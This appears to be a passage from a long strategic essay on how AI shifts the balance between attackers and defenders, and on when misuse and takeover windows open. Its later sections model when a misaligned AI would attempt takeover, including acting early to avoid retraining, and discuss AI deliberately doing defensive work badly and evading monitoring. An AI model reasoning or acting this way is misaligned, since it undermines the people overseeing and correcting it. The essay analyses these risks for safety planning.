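The model also assumes that finding a flaw closes it. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the company devices Microsoft sampled had installed an update two weeks after its release. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the update where the flaw is. IT之家 reports that Microsoft has warned that attackers may use AI to turn a fix into an attack within hours, and now advises companies not to delay monthly updates by more than three days.

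This delay can reverse the benefit of finding flaws. In the ten-flaw example, suppose each side finds five. An attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average against a computer with the latest update. Against one without it, the attacker has 7.5, because it can use its own five and work out from the update the 2.5 that only the defender found. If the defender had found nothing, the attacker would have had five against either computer, so the defender's search makes computers that update quickly safer but slow ones easier to attack.

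The model also weights every flaw equally. Tsarfaty and Begam of Microsoft found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026) that real attackers concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. If defenders can predict which flaws those are, they can do better than the totals suggest by fixing them first, since repairing a thousand obscure flaws would make much less difference.

Microsoft expects the number of known but unrepaired flaws to rise sharply for several years and then decline. This pattern resembles offensive-then-defensive scaling, but Garfinkel and Dafoe count flaws that only the attacker knows, whereas Microsoft's forecast is about publicly known flaws that many organisations have yet to fix.

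The evidence from 2026 also has a simpler explanation. Microsoft says attackers are getting the benefits of AI first, in which case their gains may come from an adoption lag rather than from the shape of the curve. If lag is the cause, attackers should lose their advantage as defenders catch up, whereas if Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, attackers could keep gaining for a while even against defenders who use the same models. Researchers could test this by tracking how often attackers still find new flaws in software whose makers search it with the newest AI from the first day. The published totals mix such software with everything else.

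### Why defence may win in the end

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in a July 2026 Windows on Theory essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, that cybersecurity is probably "defense-dominated", meaning that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers.

The argument starts from why software is insecure today. Companies earn money from new features, while security flaws often harm other people. Many hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install updates and watch their networks. People also fall for tricks such as a misspelt web address.

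AI could help with each of these. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between new features and repairs. A small charity could have AI agents install its updates and monitor its network around the clock. AI systems can also be tricked, but not in the same ways as people, so the two together may be harder to fool than either alone.

Barak's example of nearly flawless software is TeX, a typesetting program by Donald Knuth, who stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since. TeX meets the model's assumption of no new flaws unusually well, but most software doesn't, and cheap coding may tempt companies to add features even faster. Barak's case therefore depends on companies spending much of what they save on coding on security.

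Formal verification, which Barak calls the "holy grail", offers a way round this. An engineer writes a mathematical proof that a program can't fail in a particular way, and a computer checks the proof. A successful proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has found, so the engineer doesn't have to look for them one at a time. In the model's terms, the defender saturates that part of the program in a single step.

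The obstacle has been the labor required, with the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, taking 20 person-years. In the longer term, Barak expects AI to help engineers verify complex, widely used software in this way. But a proof covers only certain properties. For instance, proving that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger.

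Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI earlier and enable some new attacks in the short run. His long-run view also depends on people being able to use AI to monitor other AI. He thinks they can now, because today's models fail by misreading instructions or taking shortcuts rather than by secretly working together towards their own goals. He doesn't rule out that more capable models will scheme. If they did, more AI monitoring might not help.

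### Why biology is different

Barak is less sure about the balance in biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't analyse pathogens, but list them as a subject for future work. Their conditions still help show why the curve might not turn down.

When a defender finds a software flaw, the software's maker can fix every copy with one update. When a defender discovers that a virus could be deadly, someone still has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. If attackers and defenders both learn to design the same virus, attackers can use it until that work is done. So local defence superiority doesn't hold, at least for months. Each improvement in AI then adds to what attackers could make, and defenders who have learned the same things can do little to offset it immediately.

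Physical work also slows the attacker. As Barak points out, an attacker has to obtain materials, produce the weapon and spread it without getting caught, and such attacks are very rare compared with cyberattacks. It is uncertain how much protection this gives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is difficult, according to the report, to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back.

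Biological defence could also reach saturation without a complete list of pathogens, because air filters and protective equipment work against many of them, including ones nobody has seen before. Barak regards restrictions on what models will answer mainly as a way to gain time for building stronger defences. But building and installing air filters across a country takes much longer than sending out a software update.

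If Barak is right about cybersecurity, taking over through computer networks might become easier for some years and then much harder. The biological route might not follow the same course. An AI that could no longer break into well-defended networks might still be able to use a pathogen, and the takeover threshold would then depend on how many filters and vaccines people had produced by then.

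## Windows for misuse and windows for takeover

Air filters and vaccines would hinder a terrorist with a pathogen as much as an AI with one, but the threat from the AI would come first. A misaligned frontier model has a dangerous capability as soon as its developer has trained it, while a terrorist has to wait until that capability spreads beyond the companies that develop the best AI.

A misuse window opens when malicious people get a dangerous capability before society has prepared for it. A takeover window opens when a misaligned frontier model becomes able to overcome everyone's defences, so that C exceeds B. Defenders get some warning of misuse, because they can see what the best models can do months before most criminals can use them.

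### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner (2025) calls this period of notice an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a bioweapon, that terrorists would try, and that one attack could kill millions. But she expects an indefinite ban to fail.

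Her reason is that matching any particular model gets cheaper every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier. At that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

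Toner therefore separates two possible policy targets. A **frontier target** is the most capable systems at a given time. Building them takes hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so a government needs to watch only a few companies. A **fixed-capability target** is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The number of people who could have that ability grows every year.

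Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Export controls on chips can similarly limit who builds the largest clusters, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

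If a capability is going to spread anyway, society can use the time before it does to prepare. Toner suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest AI into widely used defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. They all count as adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. Speed limits are an older example, since they reduce pedestrian deaths without removing cars.

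Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping their newest models private for some months. Better forecasting of which capabilities are coming can also lengthen it, by letting people start preparing before the capability exists. If downloadable models trail the frontier by six months and forecasters see a capability coming six months ahead, defenders have a year to prepare.

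A year is enough only for defenders who can act within it. Suppose criminals get each frontier capability M years after it appears and defenders adopt it after L years. With steady growth of g doublings a year, criminals then have AI that is

g × (L − M) doublings

better than what defenders have. If g = 2, M is six months and L is a year, criminals are one doubling ahead. If L is three months, they are half a doubling behind. Delaying the spread by three months therefore helps as much as getting defenders to adopt three months sooner, at least for defences that depend on AI.

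Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Claude Mythos as a buffer

In 2026 Anthropic ran something close to a test of the idea. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it. The company said this was because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and other models would soon be able to do the same (quoted in Willison, 2026).

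Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first, which its programme page, *Project Glasswing*, calls a head start. The launch partners include Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. These are mostly large technology companies with good security teams, so they were probably among the defenders best able to use the model.

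According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people.

The 10,000 figure is the number of flaws found, not the number fixed. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting repairs onto people's computers, and that it would shift its help towards those steps. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the best tools, but about 200 organisations had been given or offered access.

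The US government's part in this was less orderly. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for developers to share models with it before release, then changed course less than two weeks later. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the generally available Fable 5. The April Preview was not affected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

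According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a large commercial interest in the dispute. The government's letter gave no details. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, clearing Mythos 5 for American organisations first. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

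Denying everyone access to a capability adds little to the buffer, because it delays defenders as well as attackers by a few weeks, so M and L grow together. Giving access only to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did in April, raises M alone.

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was slightly earlier, publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed AISI's hardest network. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the April Preview, defenders had about seven months between the Preview's announcement and the release of a downloadable equivalent.

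It is hard to say whether defenders used their head start well. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that strained the people who respond to them. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people were trying to patch the internet, but also expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. A disclosure usually means a defender found the flaw, so the wave is partly good news. It also means a lot of important software still had critical flaws six months after the head start began.

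Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard Mythos as an easy case. Software companies could use a private copy of the model to find and repair flaws, and a few weeks may have been enough for some of them. Vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles take far longer. A seven-month buffer would end before most of that work was done, so for biology the forecasting half of Toner's advice matters more than delaying release. In 2025, Toner thought that the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that the buffer had begun.

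Forecasting also depends on developers telling others what they find. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company might keep quiet about dangerous biological skills in its next model after seeing the government shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a protective measure. The country would then lose part of the buffer.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They wrote the essay when the June executive order was still a rumour.

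They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it has of three features:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before any harm has occurred.
- It burdens people other than those who would do the harm.
- It relies on emergency powers or executive orders in place of the normal making of law.

By Anthropic's account, the order of 12 June had all three: it was based on a possible way around some safeguards, it affected Anthropic and its customers, and the executive issued it with immediate effect.

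Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every such measure. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, and they call chip export controls modest. But they object to relying on nonproliferation. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but the main techniques of AI are public, and rivals match the leading models within months. To keep AI from spreading for longer, a government would have to license new models, restrict downloadable ones and control who may use the rest, then do the same for the next technology. If a cheaper training method then made the restrictions ineffective, a society that had neglected its defences would be worse off than one that had never relied on nonproliferation.

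Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Automated programs have for years been far better at finding flaws than unaided people, and anyone can download them. Defenders got more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time teenagers could bring down leading websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

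They argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to rework how they operate. This lag also slows defenders, but it hardly affects criminals, who don't have to wait for organisations to change. Slow adoption is therefore less reassuring when it comes to misuse. In the formula above, L is large exactly where M is small.

If nonproliferation gains only a few months, as they say, then most of the protection against misuse has to come from resilience. But resilience requires many agencies, companies and local governments to act together, which they concede the United States does badly. Seven months is little time to fix that, so I would expect some harm during the misuse window even if a government took their advice.

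### Does the buffer cover takeover?

Toner says her argument doesn't cover takeover. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is much less hopeful that societies will adapt to such machines.

She is right about the timing. When the attacker is the frontier model itself, M is zero, so the attacker is ahead of the defenders by the full gL. M may be effectively negative if a company keeps its strongest model unreleased. The Mythos approach also depends on the model reporting every flaw it finds, which a misaligned model might not do.

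But the exclusion is too broad if it means that adaptation won't help. Repairing a flaw in a browser stops both criminals and rogue AIs from exploiting it, and nearly everything on Toner's list would raise the takeover threshold. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses loss of control as one of its three worked examples, though the example concerns a gradual handover of decisions to AI, and the paper doesn't claim that its suggested measures would be enough. Forecasting still helps too, because a government that expects a dangerous frontier model in two years can begin strengthening its defences now.

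Toner's argument also applies to takeover, almost unchanged, if the first AI able to take over is loyal. Training another AI with the same capability gets cheaper every year, so a careless developer will eventually train a disloyal one. The time between the two is an adaptation buffer, and defenders would have a loyal model of the same strength to help them use it. If the takeover threshold rises during that time, the disloyal AI might arrive too late to take over, whereas with a fixed threshold it could take over whenever it arrived.

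### How a rising bar changes an AI's choice

So far the bar has determined whether an AI could take over. It also affects whether an AI would try.

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what a deliberate attempt requires. Besides being able to plan and having goals that power would serve, the AI must consider takeover as an option and care about a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. Its best takeover plan must also look better to it than its best alternative, and Carlsmith divides that comparison into five factors:

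- **Non-takeover satisfaction:** how much the AI values its best peaceful option.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the world it would control after succeeding.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Success probability:** its estimate of the chance that its plan works.
- **Failed-takeover aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.

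Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk oversimplify an AI's decision about whether to take over, because they assume it could do so very easily and in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failing, and if it disliked killing, it could choose a plan that kills no one. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

A rising takeover threshold lowers an AI's chance of success and also makes takeover less attractive to it. As defenders close off routes, an AI that is averse to killing may be left only with plans that involve killing. It may need help from AIs with other goals and have to share what it gains. What it gains may also be worth less. Carlsmith compares this to wanting a flourishing kingdom when the only way to take it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons.

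To illustrate the effect on timing, suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and cooperating with people 0.1. If an attempt now has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is 0.2. The AI can also wait, then either attempt takeover or cooperate, whichever is better by then.

| Chance of success later | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | The AI's best choice |
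|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Wait, then attempt |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | No difference |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Attempt now |

In the last row, the AI would cooperate if it waited, because 0.1 is more than 0.05. So it attacks now, when its chance of success is one in five and will never be as high again.

The AI's choice depends heavily on the assumptions. If it expects its developers to retrain or replace it, and thinks it has less than a one-in-four chance of lasting until the 80% chance with its goals intact, waiting is worth less than 0.2 and it acts now. If failure is worth −0.2, because people would delete it and hunt down its copies, acting now is worth only 0.04, and the AI cooperates even as its window closes. Developers could get the same result by making cooperation worth more than 0.2 to it. A commenter on Carlsmith's post doubts they can, and guesses that a misaligned AI would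 value the best peaceful option at close to zero. If cooperation and failure are both worth zero, even a 5% chance of success would be worth taking.

All of this assumes, as Carlsmith does, that the AI judges its chances fairly well and weighs them much as an economist would. An overconfident AI could attack at any time.

The last row may be more common than it looks. A particular model's window can close even if the bar rises more slowly than the frontier. After training, a model's weights stay the same unless people or the model itself change them, while defenders keep adopting newer AI. With two doublings a year and a pass-through of 0.5, the bar facing that model doubles every year, even though the frontier is gaining on the bar. Waiting makes sense for the model only if it can improve itself or expects later models to share its goals. If the bar were fixed, time alone would not reduce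 its chances.

A rising takeover threshold may therefore lead to earlier and weaker attempts. In the example, this is still better for people than if the AI waited, because their chance of losing control is 20% instead of 80%. If the attempt fails, they can also learn from it, provided they don't mistake it for a bug. It would be better still to cut the AI's chance of success to 5% before it noticed, but that is hard to do if the AI helps build the defences.

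The example also shows why peaceful behaviour is hard to interpret, because a disloyal AI whose prospects are improving would not attempt a takeover yet, and a loyal AI would not attempt one at all. Years without an attempt are more reassuring if defences were rising quickly and the models knew it, because a disloyal model would then have had a reason to act.

In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith agrees with MIRI's critic that the first superintelligence won't arrive in today's world, and adds that earlier models at the same company will have worked on security and monitoring. This makes Carlsmith more hopeful that no single AI will be able to take over easily. But if those earlier models joined the attack, or merely stopped working for people, the situation would look "quite dire". When the takeover threshold depends on AI defenders, it can fall as quickly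 as they change sides.

### Whether delay helps

Slowing the frontier would give defenders time to catch up. The amount depends on how close the crossing is. Suppose all AI progress stopped for six weeks, with an adoption lag of a year. Defenders would spend those weeks adopting models from the year before, so the bar would keep rising while AI stood still. If the crossing were only a few months away, the pause would postpone it by

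d / (1 − k),

where d is the length of the pause. With k = 0.5, six weeks become twelve. If the crossing were many years away, the pause would postpone it by only six weeks, because the missing progress would eventually reach the defenders too.

Real pauses are less complete. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

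*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure. The AI Futures Project modelled the pause as delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the six weeks. Even if the crossing were near and k were 0.5, the delay would be only four to six days.

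A pause by one company could also shorten the misuse buffer. If Anthropic reaches the next dangerous capability six weeks later while the makers of downloadable models keep their pace, defenders get six fewer weeks before downloadable models have that capability too. This wouldn't happen if those makers depend on copying Anthropic's models, since they would also slow down.

The better argument for the pause is the work Anthropic does during it. If thieves stole the weights of a model like Mythos, its adaptation buffer would end that day. Tighter security would make theft less likely, and would also make it harder for the model to copy itself out. Six weeks of good work on either problem could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't easily check that the work is happening. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and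 moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement.

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to develop later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's group expects the 60-to-90-day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day one. The delays are this short because researchers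 can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Four months helps a software company but does little for a vaccine programme. A waiting period would raise the takeover threshold more if the developer gave defenders access to the new model during the wait, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so that they started using it before it sped up research. This again requires a model that defenders can trust.

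Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. It would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it safely could. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI loyal. Lifland thinks it will take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

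## Danger at sudden jumps in capability

A capability jump is a burst of progress much faster than the trend before it. It leaves defenders further behind the newest AI because their tools date from before the burst, whereas a pause gives them time to catch up.

If defenders take a year to adopt anything new, a sudden jump in AI capability leaves them further behind than steady progress to the same level. If AI gains two doublings a year for ten years, defenders end up using AI two doublings weaker than the best. If AI instead stands still for nine and a half years and then gains the same 20 doublings in six months, the defenders' security checks, monitoring and staff training will all date from before the jump.

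If pass-through is full, an instant jump opens a danger window only if it is larger than AI's margin below the bar. The window then lasts as long as the adoption lag. For example, if AI is eight doublings below the bar, a jump of ten puts it two doublings above the bar until defenders have adopted the new AI, while a jump of seven opens no window. In the earlier example, where the burst took a year, the windows lasted five and 17 months.

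Nobody knows how large the margin is. Researchers have argued for years about how large a jump to expect and whether weaker AI will have changed the world before it happens.

### Whether weaker AI comes first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time very powerful AI arrives. He thought that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. He predicted that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

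The prediction is about output, so it can come true only if people use the weaker AI as well as invent it. If Christiano is right, anyone who tries to take over with the strongest AI will face opponents who already have AI that is nearly as good.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought Christiano had confused similar technology with similar impact. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain, but no chimpanzee has got 10% of the way to the Moon. Likewise, an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might achieve almost nothing compared with one that has all 20.

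Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI should improve more steadily than human abilities did, because AI companies work directly on making it useful. Evolution didn't select for the ability to build spacecraft, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can make a huge range of skills possible. AI companies might come across such a change before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

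He also doubted that weaker AI would spread easily. By 2021 researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and regulators accounted for most of the remaining delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would have helped little. If many defences face similar delays, weaker AI could exist for years without raising the takeover threshold much.

In Yudkowsky's other example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, because the other 5% would get it caught, but has reason to act once it can hide everything. A slight improvement in ability can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour. This is a good argument against relying on small failed attempts as a warning, but it doesn't show that defenders would be weak when the attempt came. If capability had risen smoothly until then, they could have been adopting better AI throughout, though without the benefit of any abilities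 the AI had hidden from them.

Events since 2021 fit parts of both views. Weaker AI did come first, and it has found thousands of software flaws for defenders to fix. But world economic growth has stayed close to its old trend, as Yudkowsky expected, and the four-year doubling of output that Christiano predicted hasn't started. Economic output is a poor guide to the takeover threshold, though, as are the surveys of AI use.

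### A kind of AI that nobody has adopted

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, expects a sudden jump in capability because he thinks the danger will come from a different kind of AI, one that learns more like a human brain. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the whole body, so the brain's basic way of learning can't be extremely complicated. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody understands how the design works, but Byrnes guesses that once someone does, they will be able to train an AI of human ability on something like a single gaming graphics card.

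Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need no more than about 30 person-years of research to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He says AI 2027 puts a similar distance at millions of person-years. He compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little. For the new kind of AI, this last stage might take up to two years, or it might happen within a single training run. Byrnes thinks this kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

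In this scenario, the takeover threshold has almost no chance to rise. Developers would probably reach superintelligence while they were still testing the new system, so nobody else would have used an earlier version. Defenders would have only what they had gained from language models.

Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. Christiano had suggested that loyal AI could use up the world's "free energy", meaning the unused opportunities that a rogue AI would need to grow, such as poorly secured chips and easily manipulated people. Byrnes replied that what counts as an opportunity depends on how capable the AI is. A much cleverer intruder may find a great deal to exploit in a computer network that offers nothing to a moderately clever one. He also doubts that a few intermediate stages would help, because he expects at least one step to be big enough to overwhelm everything before it, whether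 AI gets from today's world to superintelligence in two steps or five.

The arithmetic supports Byrnes only for some numbers. Suppose superintelligence is 40 doublings away, and an AI must get more than eight doublings ahead of defenders to win. If AI gets there in three steps, at least one step is 13 doublings or more, which exceeds the required lead. With six equal steps, each is less than seven doublings, so no AI gets the lead it needs, provided defenders have time to adopt each new generation fully before the next. Byrnes thinks such gradual progress is implausible, but both the distance and the required lead are guesses.

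His readers raised other doubts. One pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Another thought that a world full of moderately competent AI hackers and scammers would be a mess, but that it would have been forced to build some defences before anything stronger arrived.

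Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. This now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. He had used the Riemann hypothesis, unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to illustrate how an elegant answer might escape people for a long time. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic mathematician has since presented a proof produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

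This doesn't rule out a better kind of AI, which language models may even discover. But the more capable language models are by then, the more they will have helped defenders, and the bigger the jump would need to be for a takeover.

### A decisive lead without a jump

One project can get far ahead even if the field as a whole progresses gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could give a single project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat everyone else combined. The same head start is worth more when the whole field speeds up, as with OpenBrain's six-month lead. A navy a year ahead of its enemies in 1800 had slightly better ships, but an AI project a year ahead during a takeoff might have advances that would once have taken the field a decade.

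The same calculation applies to defenders. In 2023 Tom Davidson modelled a fairly gradual takeoff, in which AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them. He guessed that superintelligence would follow one to 12 months later. Although no single month in this scenario brings a dramatic jump, a ministry whose AI was a year behind would have systems that could at best just about match people when the first superintelligence arrived.

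Kokotajlo's argument requires the leader to keep its lead as AI progress accelerates. But rivals can hire its staff, steal its methods or copy its published models, and in recent years they have usually caught up within months. A close race also gives defenders stronger models sooner. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is so far ahead that it can keep its best models to itself and still sell something slightly better than its competitors' products. A company with a rival three months behind would lose customers if it held back its best models. However, a close race also makes every company more reluctant to slow down.

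### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra has proposed using the start of a burst of AI progress to prepare for the rest of it. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, she discussed "crunch time", the period after AI has automated AI research. Progress that people would otherwise expect over ten to 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. Early in this period, AI might be excellent at research but not yet very dangerous.

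Cotra wants society to use that interval to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from later generations of AI. AI systems could work on alignment, repair flaws in weapons systems and power grids, speed up the detection of new pathogens, and help governments find agreements they can all accept. Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, suggested that the organisation might keep billions of dollars ready to buy computing power for this work.

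Redirecting AI labour to defence strengthens defences and slows the frontier. In the earlier example of a burst, AI gained twelve doublings in a year, two more than defenders could cope with. If half the AI labour had gone to defence, and research progress grows with the square root of labour, AI would have gained about 8.5 doublings. No window of danger would have opened, even if the defensive work had achieved nothing.

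Cotra acknowledged that a company that did this alone would risk losing its lead. She hoped that a clear warning, with perhaps six to 18 months left before superintelligence, would persuade companies to act together. She also wanted them to pause just before the burst, because she thought 12 months was too little time to prepare fully.

Her plan needs a period in which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but still weak enough for people to control. People have to notice that this period is approaching, and it has to last at least six months or a year without extraordinary efforts to slow AI progress. If AI went from broad competence to superintelligence in days or weeks, as it might in Byrnes's scenario, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

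Six months is also very short for physical defences such as vaccine stockpiles. Cotra expects AI to be better at tasks where success is quickly apparent, so it might write a good plan for making protective equipment but be poor at running the factories for a year. She therefore recommends that people start now on the work that AI is least likely to speed up later.

The plan could also fail if AI is good only at AI research. Companies work hardest on coding and research skills, so the first automated researchers might be little use for biology, diplomacy or even AI safety. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that an AI with such narrow skills wouldn't be very dangerous in itself. Cotra replied that it might still discover a method for building something much more general. People would then know they were in crunch time, perhaps with months to go, but have no AI that could help them.

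This is less likely because much AI safety research resembles other AI research, and AI was already greatly speeding up safety researchers' work in 2025. Developers could also use AI that is good at AI research to train models with the missing skills. Byrnes is more pessimistic about the new kind of AI he expects. He thinks that once it is good enough to help with alignment, inventing superintelligence will be easier for it than solving alignment.

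Misaligned AI could also defeat the plan by deliberately doing the work badly. Wiblin thought this problem was worst for alignment research, where people would be asking an untrustworthy AI to make itself trustworthy. Cotra disagreed, arguing that such an AI would have a reason to do every kind of defensive work badly. It would not want people to have good biological defences if it might one day want to threaten them with a pathogen, and it would not want to help them think more clearly if it feared discovery.

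Cotra said that developers don't need to be sure their AI is loyal before they begin using it, but they need some way to rely on its work. Checking everything would lose much of the speed that makes AI labour valuable, but if they stop checking, they may give the AI the power to take control.

### Losing control smoothly

Humans could also lose control of AI without a sudden jump in capability or any obvious turning point. In 2026 the non-profit research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this process. The model treats the AI labour that builds new AI as two pools.

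Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of AI, while uncooperative labour hinders this. EleutherAI defines uncooperative labour as behaviour that later, better audits would flag as bad and that tends to pass itself on to new models. Each kind of labour produces more of itself, but cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

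Developers counter misbehaviour with monitoring, audits and corrections, whose effect depends on how much of the misbehaviour they cover and how quickly they fix it. Cooperative AI helps with this work, while uncooperative AI finds new ways to evade these measures. If oversight falls behind, developers lose the AI help they were relying on to catch up.

The model measures progress by the ratio of AI labour to the human labour that builds AI. When the two are equal, which EleutherAI calls parity, AI has doubled the pace that people could manage alone. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Oversight holds in some runs. In the median failing run, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity. In the fastest failures, it passes 20% when AI labour is only twice human labour, about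 five months after parity.

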